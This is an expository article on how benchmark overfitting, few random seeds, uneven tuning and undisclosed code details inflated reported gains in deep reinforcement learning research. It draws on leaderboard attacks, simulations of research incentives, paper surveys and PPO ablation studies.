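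*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a competition leaderboard in which a contestant submits k sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined answer beats chance by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of labels in the test set. With 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, this is about 7 percentage points. Picking the best of the 400 random submissions would give only about 2.3 points, by the best-of-k formula. Using feedback to guide later attempts can therefore inflate scores much faster than reporting the best of many attempts.

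Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Contestants then learn almost nothing from small random differences, and the worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root. Dwork and colleagues proposed a similar filter that reveals the holdout score, with random noise added, only when it disagrees with the training score.

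The attack is a worst case, and ordinary contestants do much less harm. Blum and Hardt also reanalysed 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a contest to predict photo quality, and found little overfitting. They suggest that if people use a test set only to check whether their latest attempt scores well above their previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Rankings on ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, also held up after years of reuse.

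It is unclear how much of that reassurance carries over to RL. Conferences that accept only clear improvements on the record resemble the Ladder, but RL researchers run the benchmark on their own computers, so they can see every score in full as often as they like, including unpublished ones. The margins between methods are also often unreliable because each score comes from only three or five seeds.

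The sample is also much smaller. When the question is whether a *method* works in general, each environment counts as one test case, even though an RL simulator can produce unlimited episodes. Atari has 57 environments. In these theories the error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so 57 games would allow an error about eight times as large as 4,000 labels would. This comparison is rough, because the games are not a random sample from any population and a game score carries more information than a yes-or-no answer.

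The problem has recurred with language models, where developers search for good prompts by testing them repeatedly on the same questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting method that freezes the shortlist of prompts after the search and evaluates it on repeated splits of the data.

### What later papers inherit

Dehghani and colleagues call benchmarks "stateful", meaning that entering one late is different from entering it early. By then, earlier entrants have published hyperparameters, code and tricks that work on it, and newcomers copy them. Even a paper that uses the standard settings and tunes nothing benefits from all the tuning that produced those settings. A method that can't use the accumulated tricks starts at a disadvantage, even if it would be better with tricks of its own.

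Useless parts of a method can survive this process. One of the four complaints in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) is that researchers propose several changes at once without testing which of them matter, so readers assume they need them all. The paper cites work by Gábor Melis and colleagues on language modelling, where a series of published improvements turned out to come from better hyperparameter tuning. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a network design that had hardly changed since 1997, beat its supposed successors. The paper also cites a 2009 review of search engine research, which found that papers kept beating the same weak baselines with little cumulative improvement.

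Researchers also reuse the tasks from earlier papers. Dehghani and colleagues note that reviewers often object when a paper omits a familiar benchmark, so researchers learn to include familiar ones. They worry that this favours small changes to existing methods, because a completely new approach must immediately compete with methods that others have tuned for years.

The choice of tasks can change how methods rank. One study tested this with published results for seven methods on RL Unplugged, an offline RL benchmark that includes 46 Atari games and nine simulated control tasks. It compared the ranking on each task with the overall ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was about 0.49 for Atari and 0.54 for the control tasks. A correlation near 0.5 means that a typical task reverses the overall order of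 about five of the 21 possible pairs of methods. The ranking on Atari also differed depending on whether scores were combined across games by mean or by median.

Whoever chooses the tasks therefore has some influence over which method wins. The finding is limited, though, because it compares single tasks with a whole suite. A selection of 40 games would presumably agree with the full 46 much better than a single game would. Some of the disagreement could be noise, although Dehghani and colleagues chose offline RL because its results are more stable. They don't show that anybody picked tasks to favour a method.

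Even on Atari, researchers had a lot of freedom in how they tested their agents. Some papers used 49 games and others 57. Some measured the agent every 200,000 frames and others every million. Some tuned hyperparameters for each game separately, while others used one setting for all. Dehghani and colleagues argue that when a field has no fixed rules, researchers can end up fitting the benchmark to their model, possibly without realizing it.

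### A gain in three parts

A simple model shows why fitting to a benchmark is hard to see from inside it. The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Write the measured gain of a new method over its baseline as

s = g + b + e

Here g is the transferable part of the gain, which the method would keep on average across the wider range of problems that researchers care about. The benchmark-specific part, b, is any further advantage that exists only on this benchmark, and e is noise from the random seeds. We assume that the three are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances σg², σb² and σe². The zero mean implies that a typical new idea makes no difference.

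A reader sees only s. The expected transferable part is then

E[g | s] = s · σg² / (σg² + σb² + σe²)

Each of the three parts accounts for a share of a measured gain in proportion to its variance. If ideas differ a lot in how well they suit the benchmark but only a little in general quality, an idea with an unusually high score probably suits the benchmark unusually well.

If the variances of the transferable, benchmark-specific and luck components are 1, 4 and 1, the transferable part is on average one sixth of the measured gain. Of a 600-point gain, an average of 100 points would transfer, 400 would be specific to the benchmark and 100 would be luck. Running more seeds reduces only the luck, so even with unlimited seeds, when σe² falls to zero, the transferable share rises only to one fifth.

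The table applies the formula to a published gain of 600 points under several assumptions.

| Variances of g, b and e | Expected gain after a re-run with new seeds | Expected gain in new environments |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 1 | 500 | 100 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 500 | 400 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 200 | 100 |
| 1, 4, 0 (unlimited seeds) | 600 | 120 |

The first two rows describe fields that differ in whether most of the progress is real or specific to the benchmark. But an independent laboratory that repeats the experiment exactly, with the same code, tasks and settings, will find a gain of about 500 points in either field and report a successful replication. To tell the two fields apart, it would have to test the methods in new environments.

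This is why audits of single papers can miss the effect. An auditor can check that a paper used enough seeds, reported all its runs and released working code, but these checks all deal with e. Tuning the baseline more helps somewhat, because the baseline can then also fit the benchmark, but the comparison still uses the same tasks. The benchmark-specific part is also a real property of the method, since the agent does run faster in HalfCheetah. It is an error only if someone takes it as a sign of how the method will do elsewhere.

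Fit to the benchmark also builds up from paper to paper, unlike the luck of a good random seed. When a later paper adopts a winning method and trains it again, the old seeds' luck is gone, but the fit to the benchmark remains because it is in the code and settings. If ten papers in a row each added 100 points of transferable gain and 400 points of fit to the benchmark, the benchmark score would rise by 5,000 points, of which only 1,000 would carry over outside the benchmark.

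Even under these pessimistic assumptions, a badly overfit field can still make some real progress by selecting on the benchmark. The transferable part averages zero across all new ideas but is above zero for the average winner. Trying more ideas raises the winners' average further, although the benchmark score rises six times as fast.

A method may suit a new environment, or fail to suit it, by chance. A result on one extra task is therefore weak evidence, and researchers need several tasks to average out these accidents. The new tasks must also differ enough from the benchmark. Chen and colleagues show that if a second automatic grader shares a fraction λ of the first one's bias, it will overstate the improvement by λ times the growth in that bias. The same algebra applies to environments. If the new tasks share half of the benchmark's peculiarities, as another MuJoCo robot might, the gain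 of 600 points in the first row would shrink to 300 instead of 100, and the method would look three times as general as it is.

The three parts may not be independent. If a change that suits Atari makes a method worse elsewhere, the formula is too optimistic. A benchmark-specific part also doesn't always come from tuning, since a sensible method can happen to be good at Atari. Nobody can measure σb² from the benchmark, so the model doesn't show how overfitted RL was.

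### Why careful habits can lose ground

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) built a simulation in which careful laboratories eventually lose out to less careful ones. Writing mainly about psychology and medicine, they argue that laboratories which publish more also train more students and attract more imitators, so their habits spread whether or not those habits produce true results.

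The simulation has 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Each has a certain power, the chance of detecting a true effect, and a level of effort, which stands for everything that prevents false positives. Effort also takes time. If W is the power and e the effort (on a scale from 1 to 100), the false-positive rate is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

and the chance of starting a new study at each step is 1 − 0.2·log₁₀(e). Laboratories can publish new findings only if they are positive. At every step an old laboratory closes, and a new one copies the methods of a successful one, with small random changes.

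In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort level of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. Even then, about 36% of positive findings are false, because true hypotheses are so rare. With the same power and the lowest effort, the false-positive rate is 67% and about 88% of positive findings are false. But in the model, a laboratory at the lowest effort publishes almost nine times as many papers as one at the starting level. When Smaldino and McElreath held power constant and let effort evolve, effort fell steadily and false discoveries came to dominate the literature.

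None of the simulated scientists cheats or plans anything. In a follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) write that methods will get worse "even if no one actively changes their behaviour strategically". This is the closest formal counterpart to Nair's view that researchers implicitly tuned to the benchmarks.

Replication slowed the decline in the simulation but didn't stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the reward for a new finding. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) reprogrammed the model from its written description and found a coding error in the original that had kept laboratories from acting on their own replication rates. In the corrected version, replication rose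 to nearly 100% of studies, then declined once careless new research brought greater rewards. The main conclusion stands because effort still collapsed in this version.

In RL, effort would mean running more seeds, tuning the baselines and testing each component separately, all of which use computing time that could go into another paper. But the model fits RL only loosely. It treats findings as either true or false, while benchmark gains vary in size. RL researchers also often share code, which makes a re-run much easier than repeating a psychology experiment. Re-runs are less useful in RL, however, because a benchmark-specific gain would pass an exact replication and its laboratory would face no penalty. Smaldino and McElreath's real-world data cover only the social and behavioural sciences. In 44 reviews of papers published between 1960 and 2011, the average power to detect a small effect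 was 24%, and it hadn't improved despite six decades of complaints. The simulation shows that selection alone can make research worse, but it doesn't show whether this happened in RL.

### Do mathematical ideas bring extra knobs?

In the Latent Space interview, Nair complained that academia rewards mathematical ideas over simple ones, that mathematical ideas bring extra knobs, and that these knobs make overfitting possible. Nair added that the ideas that actually work have fewer knobs and generalize to many problems. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the rest.

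In a July 2018 critique, Lipton and Steinhardt wrote that peer review places a premium on technical novelty, so researchers emphasize complex models and fancy mathematics. Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced colleague advised that a paper needed more equations. The colleague didn't approve of this, but knew that even equations that are hard to decipher tend to convince reviewers of a paper's depth. Lipton and Steinhardt call mathematics that impresses readers without clarifying anything "mathiness".

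Their evidence consists of examples and personal experience, and they say they are speculating about causes. They write about machine learning as a whole and mention deep RL only briefly, as a field with similar evaluation problems. Still, two insiders independently described the same incentive, one of them while it was in effect.

Decorative mathematics can mislead reviewers, but it leaves the algorithm unchanged and gives researchers nothing extra to tune. "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", by Lipton and Steinhardt, doesn't claim otherwise, and most of its examples fit this pattern. One is a theorem in the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training procedure. The theorem covered a simpler class of problems than the ones people use Adam for, and its proof later turned out to be wrong, but Adam worked well anyway. Another is a passage on "staged strong Doeblin chains"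 in one of Steinhardt's papers, which had little to do with the algorithm it accompanied.

Mathematics that changes the algorithm can add parameters that someone has to set. When a derivation adds a term to the quantity an agent maximizes, for example, someone usually has to choose the term's weight. SAC's designers had to set the weight of its entropy term separately for each robot, through the reward scale. DDPG's Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which came from a mathematical model of random motion, also added parameters, and they brought no meaningful benefit in Patterson and colleagues' tests. The second link is therefore plausible, and these cases fit it.

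Many tunable settings are engineering choices unrelated to theory, and papers without equations have them too. Examples on Atari include the image size and whether losing a life ends a training episode. Theory can remove the need to tune a setting if a derivation gives the right value.

Hyperparameters can cause overfitting when they strongly affect the score and have a different best value in each environment, as SAC's reward scale did. A hyperparameter that barely affects the score leaves little room to overfit, and one whose best value is the same everywhere does no harm once someone has found it. A proper test of Nair's explanation would count the hyperparameters that meet both conditions in a sample of mathematical and simple RL methods, then compare how much of each group's lead remains in environments not used for tuning.

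## Surveys of what papers ran and reported

Whether selection bias inflated real results depends on how researchers worked. Papers often give the number of seeds, sometimes give the variation between them, and seldom give a full count of the settings tried, but the best-of-k formula needs all three. Surveys of published papers can therefore show that selection bias was possible, but they can't measure its size. A paper with three seeds and a vague account of its tuning may still report a real improvement.

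### Benchmarks as the main evidence

Inflated benchmark scores do more harm in a field that relies on little other evidence. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) surveyed the RL papers at NeurIPS 2022. They searched keywords and titles for "reinforcement learning", found 188 papers, and removed the mainly theoretical ones, leaving 144. They then noted which of four kinds of experiment each paper contained.

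| Kind of experiment | Papers (of 144) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking: comparing the performance of two or more methods | 131 | 91% |
| Ablation: checking how settings or components affect performance | 73 | 51% |
| Scientific testing: investigating how a method works | 51 | 35% |
| Qualitative illustration | 49 | 34% |

Nearly every paper compared scores, and about half had no ablation to show which setting or component produced them. The survey covers a single conference in the last year of the period Nair described. It recorded only which kinds of experiment papers ran, so it has no data on seeds, tuning budgets or error bars.

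### Few runs, often without error bars

Jordan and colleagues cite six well-known papers that used one, three or five seeds per task, including those that introduced DDPG, TRPO, PPO, SAC and Rainbow. According to Colas and colleagues, every deep RL paper that Peter Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some averaged only their best runs. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues later reported that the number of runs per paper fell after DQN.

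The most detailed counts come from cooperative multi-agent RL, a neighbouring area in which several agents learn to work as a team. Many of its methods extend DQN, DDPG or PPO, but its benchmarks are different. For *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues collected 75 papers published between 2016 and April 2022 at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. They manually recorded each paper's algorithms, tasks, number of runs and measures of uncertainty.

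| Omission or limitation | Papers (of 75) |
|---|---|
| Number of independent training runs not stated | 22 |
| No measure of spread between runs | 26 |
| No statistical test | 74 |
| Only one environment | 37 |
| No ablation | 42 |
| No public code | 39 |

Some of the 26 papers without a measure of spread had only one run, so they had no spread to report. Gorsane and colleagues also examined 37 papers outside the main sample, a mixture of unpublished work and papers on non-cooperative problems. These stated the number of runs about as often as those in the main sample (70% against 71%), but a smaller share gave a measure of spread (57% against 65%).

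The follow-up *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022. The share of papers stating how many test episodes they used fell from a peak of 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, and the reporting of spread did not meaningfully change. Singh and colleagues call the fall alarming, but with so few papers, a drop of this size could easily be chance.

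### Freedom to choose the tasks

Half of the 75 multi-agent papers tested on only one environment. Thirty-seven papers used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), and 13 of those used nothing else. In SMAC, a team of agents controls units from the video game StarCraft II and fights a computer-controlled army on one of many maps. Researchers had no agreed set of maps, and most papers tested only a few. Half of the maps that Gorsane and colleagues recorded appeared in just one or two papers, which usually gave no reason for choosing them.

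Gorsane and colleagues showed that the choice of maps can change the result of a comparison. They reanalysed the original SMAC experiments, which had five runs of four algorithms on 14 maps. Across all 14, the best algorithm was QMIX, which combines the agents' separate value estimates through a neural network. It beat VDN, an older method that adds the estimates up. When they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection for a paper in this area, QMIX and VDN performed equally well, and VDN learned from less experience.

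This proves that a normal-looking choice of maps can erase a method's lead. It doesn't show how often that happens, because it required finding only one such choice among the 3,003 ways to choose 6 maps from 14. It also doesn't show that any researcher chose maps after looking at the results. Atari researchers had less freedom to choose when they reported the full set of 57 games. MuJoCo papers usually covered only a few robots, so adding or dropping one could matter more.

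### Tuning that papers leave out

Tuning is the hardest practice to survey, because surveys can only count what papers disclose. Eimer and colleagues write that most RL papers report only the final hyperparameters or the results of a grid search, and rarely list the seeds used for tuning. Readers then can't tell whether the published score comes from the same lucky seeds used to choose the hyperparameters. Eimer and colleagues give no count to support their description of the field.

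They also say that many papers tune only two or three hyperparameters, and cite the PPO paper as an example. They criticize this because neglected hyperparameters can ruin a method's performance, but tuning so few also suggests limited room for selection bias. By the earlier formula, a full search over three hyperparameters inflates a score only a little more than half as much as one over seven. But the reported search leaves out whatever the designer adjusted informally beforehand.

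There is indirect evidence that undisclosed details matter. When Gorsane and colleagues compared published results for QMIX, the most popular algorithm in their sample, they found very different win rates on the same maps. Differences in SMAC version and training length explained part of the variation. But on the map MMM2, results still disagreed between papers that matched on both of these and on every other detail they reported. Chance probably accounts for some of the gap, since papers typically used five runs. A new method's apparent lead over QMIX therefore depended on which group's QMIX results it was compared with.

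Gorsane and colleagues counted 150 algorithms in the 75 papers, and 73% of them appeared in only one paper. Most of the algorithms therefore have no second paper in the sample with results that could confirm or contradict the first. Some were too recent for anyone to have followed up.

### What the NeurIPS programme changed

In 2019, NeurIPS tried to improve reproducibility across machine learning with a three-part programme: a policy that encouraged researchers to release code, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers, and a checklist that every author had to fill in. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reported the results.

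The clearest change was in code sharing. Fewer than half of accepted NeurIPS papers came with code in 2018, compared with 74.4% in 2019. Some of the increase may reflect a wider trend, since ICML, another large conference, reached 67% in 2019 after encouraging authors to share their code. NeurIPS allowed authors to submit a rewritten version of their code instead of the program that produced the published results. A rewritten version could hide details like the exploration phase that the SAC paper left out.

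The checklist covers several of the conditions for selection bias. It includes items on the range of hyperparameters considered, the method used to choose among them, the exact number of evaluation runs, and clearly defined error bars. Submitters marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of the 6,743 submissions. Theory papers explain only part of that share, since submitters chose theory as the main subject for 9% of submissions.

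Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers. Papers with more "yes" answers were often more likely to be accepted, but the topic or the reviewers' expectations could explain the link. Nobody knows how accurate the answers were. Researchers said they had provided code at the start for about 40% of submissions, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers, though some reviewers may have missed the code. About a third of reviewers found the checklist useful for judging a paper.

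The checklist has no questions about whether researchers tuned the baseline as much as the new method, or how many earlier versions of the method they tested on the benchmark and dropped. An author could honestly answer "yes" to every item about experiments and still report an unfair comparison.

The reproduction challenge had a different limitation. Pineau and colleagues focused on reproducibility in the narrow sense of repeating an experiment with the same data and tools, and a benchmark-specific gain would pass that test. Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, and conference reviewers assessed 84 of the resulting reports. Pineau and colleagues give no overall success rate because they found that most reports didn't reduce to a single score.

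### Similar habits in cybersecurity research

A review of deep RL for cybersecurity, *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problems persisted after the checklist. The review started with 1,603 papers and kept 66, published from 2018 to 2025, that appeared in highly ranked venues or had many citations. These papers apply RL to tasks such as detecting intruders and finding software flaws. Two reviewers independently rated each paper for 11 problems and agreed on 81.5% of the ratings. Where the evidence was ambiguous, they gave the paper the benefit of the doubt. Three of the problems concern selection bias and the source of reported gains.

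| What the reviewers looked for | Missing | Partial | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters reported | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Variation across training runs analysed | 38 | 6 | 22 |
| Gains traced to the learned policy | 15 | 18 | 33 |

More than half of the papers did not examine variation between training runs, a worse rate than in the multi-agent sample. The third row concerns agents that score well because the researcher gave them powerful actions or extra information. McFadden and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which an agent edits a record of a malicious program's behaviour until a detector classifies it as harmless. Agents that chose edits at random did well, so much of the performance came from the available edits rather than from learning.

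These counts provide little direct evidence about research on Atari or MuJoCo. Cybersecurity is an applied area whose researchers often build their own environments, and many of them are probably security specialists first and RL specialists second. Because they share few benchmarks, they have less chance to overfit one collectively. The counts also pool eight years of papers, so they show that the habits were common over the period as a whole, but not whether the newest papers were better or worse.

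### The cost of doing it properly

Researchers can reasonably answer complaints about small samples by pointing out that large ones often take too much computing power. In their 2023 guide, Patterson and colleagues note that RL experiments have grown as fast as computers have become cheaper. Researchers now commonly test agents with millions of parameters on dozens of tasks, each with the equivalent of 30 days of experience, and the scale of these experiments often conflicts with the need for statistical evidence. In multi-agent papers, researchers used to run 10 to 20 repetitions on an earlier StarCraft benchmark, but ran only about five on SMAC. Gorsane and colleagues suggest this may be because SMAC takes more computing power.

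Jordan and colleagues estimated how many runs reliable comparisons would require. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks and treated the results as the true scores. From these runs they drew 1,000 simulated experiments at each of several sample sizes, from 10 seeds to 1,000. For each experiment, they calculated 95% confidence intervals with the bootstrap and checked whether the intervals contained the true scores. When every task counted equally, the intervals became trustworthy only at around 100 seeds per task. Even then, they were 0.15 wide on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1.

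Identifying the best algorithm sometimes took 1,000 seeds or more, particularly when the leading algorithms performed similarly. Larger performance gaps took fewer seeds to detect, so a small sample is less of a problem when the improvement is large.

Jordan and colleagues calculate that the well-known papers with one to five seeds would have needed at least 20 to 50 times as much computing to get reliable intervals. On the full Atari benchmark, five seeds require 285 training runs for each method, and a hundred seeds would require 5,700, before any tuning. They conclude that the community is unlikely ever to devote enough computing to rigorous benchmarking, and that researchers should therefore make weaker claims about rankings and put more effort into small, controlled experiments on how methods work.

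A hundred seeds per game may be more than Atari needs, because an average over 57 games is less noisy than an average over 14 tasks. Gorsane and colleagues recommend doing only 10 runs per task and pooling the results across tasks to estimate uncertainty. The two groups disagree about how far the bootstrap can be trusted with so few runs, but both standards are well above the three to five seeds that were common.

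The computing that training requires explains the small number of runs better than it explains the poor reporting. A researcher who has trained five agents can state that number and show the spread of their scores without any more training, yet 22 of the 75 multi-agent papers omitted the number of runs and 26 omitted the spread. Habit may be part of the reason. Patterson and colleagues suggest that many newcomers to RL brought practices from other branches of machine learning that don't suit it. Neither explanation implies bad faith, but a lucky score is just as inflated whatever the reason for using few seeds.

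## How much of the reported gains came from settings and code details

Surveys can show that researchers had the opportunity to tune, but measuring the effect of tuning takes experiments. These experiments usually keep the algorithm fixed, change one setting or code detail, and measure how much the score changes. If details that papers barely mention can change a score as much as a new algorithm does, some of the published improvements are due to those details.

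### Network size, codebase and seed

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, varied one hyperparameter at a time for TRPO and DDPG on Hopper and HalfCheetah, averaging five runs for each value. The effect of a setting often depended on the task. A larger policy network helped both algorithms a lot on HalfCheetah and much less on Hopper. Earlier papers had multiplied DDPG's rewards by 0.1 to stabilize training, but on HalfCheetah the agent did much better with unscaled rewards.

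Islam and colleagues also found that published scores for the same baseline differed. For TRPO on HalfCheetah, one benchmarking paper had reported an average return of 1,914 after about 25,000 episodes. Islam and colleagues started from a version of the same code, combined the best settings from their sweeps, and got 3,576 in about half as many episodes. A new method that scored 3,000 would look much better than TRPO if compared with the first result, but worse if compared with the second.

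Some of the same researchers then ran a larger study with four algorithms, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017). They trained each agent for two million steps, with five seeds per setting. On Hopper, PPO averaged 2,790 when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. On HalfCheetah, the same change lowered its average from 2,201 to −1,180. Both network sizes were common in published work. TRPO, in its original code, scored slightly higher on Hopper with the larger network.

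A researcher who enlarges the network and changes nothing else gets the score of 61, which is probably far below what the larger network could achieve. Henderson and colleagues found that PPO's updates changed the policy about 34 times as much with the larger network, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. They suggest that a smaller clipping range or learning rate might compensate. The experiment therefore shows how badly an untuned baseline can do, but it is weak evidence about which network is better.

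Code mattered too. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters.

| TRPO implementation | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

The OpenAI version of TRPO scored highest on Hopper and lowest on HalfCheetah, so it wasn't worse across the board. But the choice of code could decide a comparison between algorithms. With the same network size, PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah, about 2,000 points more than TRPO in the OpenAI code but only 262 more than TRPO in the original code. With five seeds each, the standard error of the smaller gap is about 350 points, so that gap could easily be chance.

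The best-known result in both papers came from changing only the random seed. The researchers ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, split the runs at random into two groups of five, and plotted each group's average. The curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. Both papers report the same test statistic, so they describe a single experiment. A valid test would give a p-value this low for only about one random split in 600. Either the split was unusual, or the test, which the researchers averaged over the whole training curve, produced too low a p-value. The same procedure on Hopper showed no significant difference (p = 0.18). Colas and colleagues later got the same kind of false difference with DDPG, so the evidence that seeds alone can produce one doesn't depend on this example.

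### Nine changes in PPO's code

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identified nine changes in OpenAI's standard PPO code, besides clipping the probability ratio, that were missing from the TRPO code used for comparison. The PPO paper omitted these changes or treated them as minor details, and researchers generally credited PPO's lead over TRPO to the clipping.

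1. **Value clipping** limits how far each value estimate can move in one round of updates.
2. **Reward scaling** divides every reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards.
3. **Orthogonal initialization** starts the networks from a special kind of random weights, with a different scale in each layer.
4. **Learning-rate annealing** lowers the learning rate during training, on some tasks.
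5. **Reward clipping** cuts off rewards outside a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10.
6. **Observation normalization** rescales the inputs to have mean 0 and variance 1.
7. **Observation clipping** cuts off extreme inputs, usually beyond −10 or 10.
8. **Tanh activations** replace other functions between the layers of the networks.
9. **Gradient clipping** shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds 0.5.

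Almost all of these code changes work just as well with TRPO, so Engstrom and colleagues could train both PPO and TRPO with and without them. They trained at least 80 agents for each number in the table.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the code changes (standard PPO) | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
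| TRPO without them (standard TRPO) | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, standard PPO led standard TRPO by 501 points. Without the code changes, PPO did slightly worse than TRPO.

How much of the lead comes from the code changes depends on which change is made first. On Walker2d, switching from TRPO to PPO's update loses 56 points, and adding the code changes afterward gains 557. If the code changes are added to TRPO first, they gain 259 points, and switching to PPO's update then gains another 242. The next table shows this calculation for all three tasks.

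| Task | PPO's lead over TRPO | Gain from code changes, if added last | Gain from code changes, if added first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 501 | 557 (111%) | 259 (52%) |
| Hopper | 470 | 371 (79%) | 423 (90%) |
| Humanoid | 220 | 132 (60%) | 444 (202%) |

A share above 100% means that switching to PPO's update by itself lowered the score. In either order, the code changes account for more than half of PPO's lead on every task, which supports the paper's main conclusion.

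Engstrom and colleagues summarize their results with two measures, "average algorithmic improvement" and "average code-level improvement". For each task, both measures report the larger of two absolute differences rather than their average. On Walker2d, this gives 242 for the algorithm and 557 for the code. Averaging the absolute differences would give 149 and 408 on Walker2d, 73 and 397 on Hopper, and 156 and 288 on Humanoid. The code still matters more on all three tasks, though on Humanoid by less than a factor of two.

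The choice of algorithm mattered on Humanoid. With the code changes, TRPO beat PPO by 224 points, and without them PPO beat TRPO by 88. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. An algorithm's advantage can therefore reverse when other parts of the code change, so a single comparison of PPO with TRPO can't show which is better.

Unequal tuning may explain part of TRPO's win over PPO. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of code changes for TRPO and varied its update limit on a schedule during training. For PPO, they tuned the learning rates and clipping range but kept OpenAI's standard combination of code changes.

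The researchers had too little computing power to test all nine changes separately, so they fully tested only the first four. They trained PPO on Humanoid and Walker2d with all 16 combinations of those four, using five seeds and the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each made a large difference, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores. The experiment did not measure how much the other five changes contributed.

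The large samples were necessary because scores varied so much between agents. The confidence interval for PPO on Walker2d implies a standard deviation of roughly 600 points. With five seeds instead of 80, each average would have a standard error of about 270 points, more than the 242-point difference between PPO and TRPO when both had the code changes.

### PPO without clipping

If the code changes produced most of PPO's gains, PPO might not need clipping. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that clipping works as intended. Each round of updates starts with the new policy identical to the old one, so all the probability ratios equal 1 and the first step is the same as it would be without clipping. If a step moves a ratio past the limit, clipping removes the incentive to move it further but doesn't pull it back. How far the policy moves therefore depends a lot on the learning rate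 and other optimizer details.

Engstrom and colleagues found that the code changes affected how PPO learned, as well as its score. They compared training on Humanoid with and without the changes. In both versions, the largest ratios between the new and old policies' action probabilities repeatedly exceeded the limit that clipping is supposed to enforce, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. Without the code changes, the divergence kept growing during training, while with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell.

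Engstrom and colleagues then removed clipping and searched for the best combination of code changes. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. All three scores are higher than those of PPO with clipping but without the code changes, although the confidence intervals overlap on Walker2d. They conclude that PPO without clipping often matches standard PPO, which is true on Humanoid and nearly true on Hopper. On Walker2d, standard PPO scored 425 points higher, so clipping seems to have helped there.

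### More than fifty choices

Changing one setting at a time can mislead because many settings have to change together, as PPO's collapse with a larger network suggests. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google tried to avoid this problem in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). "On-policy" methods, such as PPO, learn from data that the current policy has just gathered. The researchers built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks.

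*What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) sorted design choices into eight groups, such as network design or normalization, because setting all of them at random nearly always included a bad value that ruined the training. The study varied everything within one group at random and kept the rest close to PPO's usual settings. It trained three agents for each combination and took their median score. It then judged each value of a choice by the 95th percentile of these scores across all combinations that included it. This is roughly the score a researcher could expect after trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group.

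The policy's behaviour before training had one of the strongest effects on performance, though papers rarely mentioned it. Agents learned faster if their first actions were small, centred on zero and almost independent of what they observed. Making the weights in the policy network's last layer 100 times smaller achieves most of this. That change alone raised the score on Humanoid by 66%, a gain large enough to justify a paper if it had come from a new algorithm.

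Other effects varied from task to task. Normalizing the value function's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped a little on Hopper and Ant, and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues had found that a form of value normalization helped on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they had switched off value clipping, which may interact with normalization. Value clipping, the first of PPO's nine code changes, lowered scores at every threshold they tried, yet it had stayed in one of the most popular RL programs for years.

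The same study also provides some of the best evidence that PPO's central idea is good. The researchers compared six formulas for updating the policy, and PPO's did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth, HalfCheetah. It still did best on Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest tasks, after the researchers had picked good settings for each of the other formulas. Neither task was in the PPO paper, so nobody had tuned the study's PPO settings for them.

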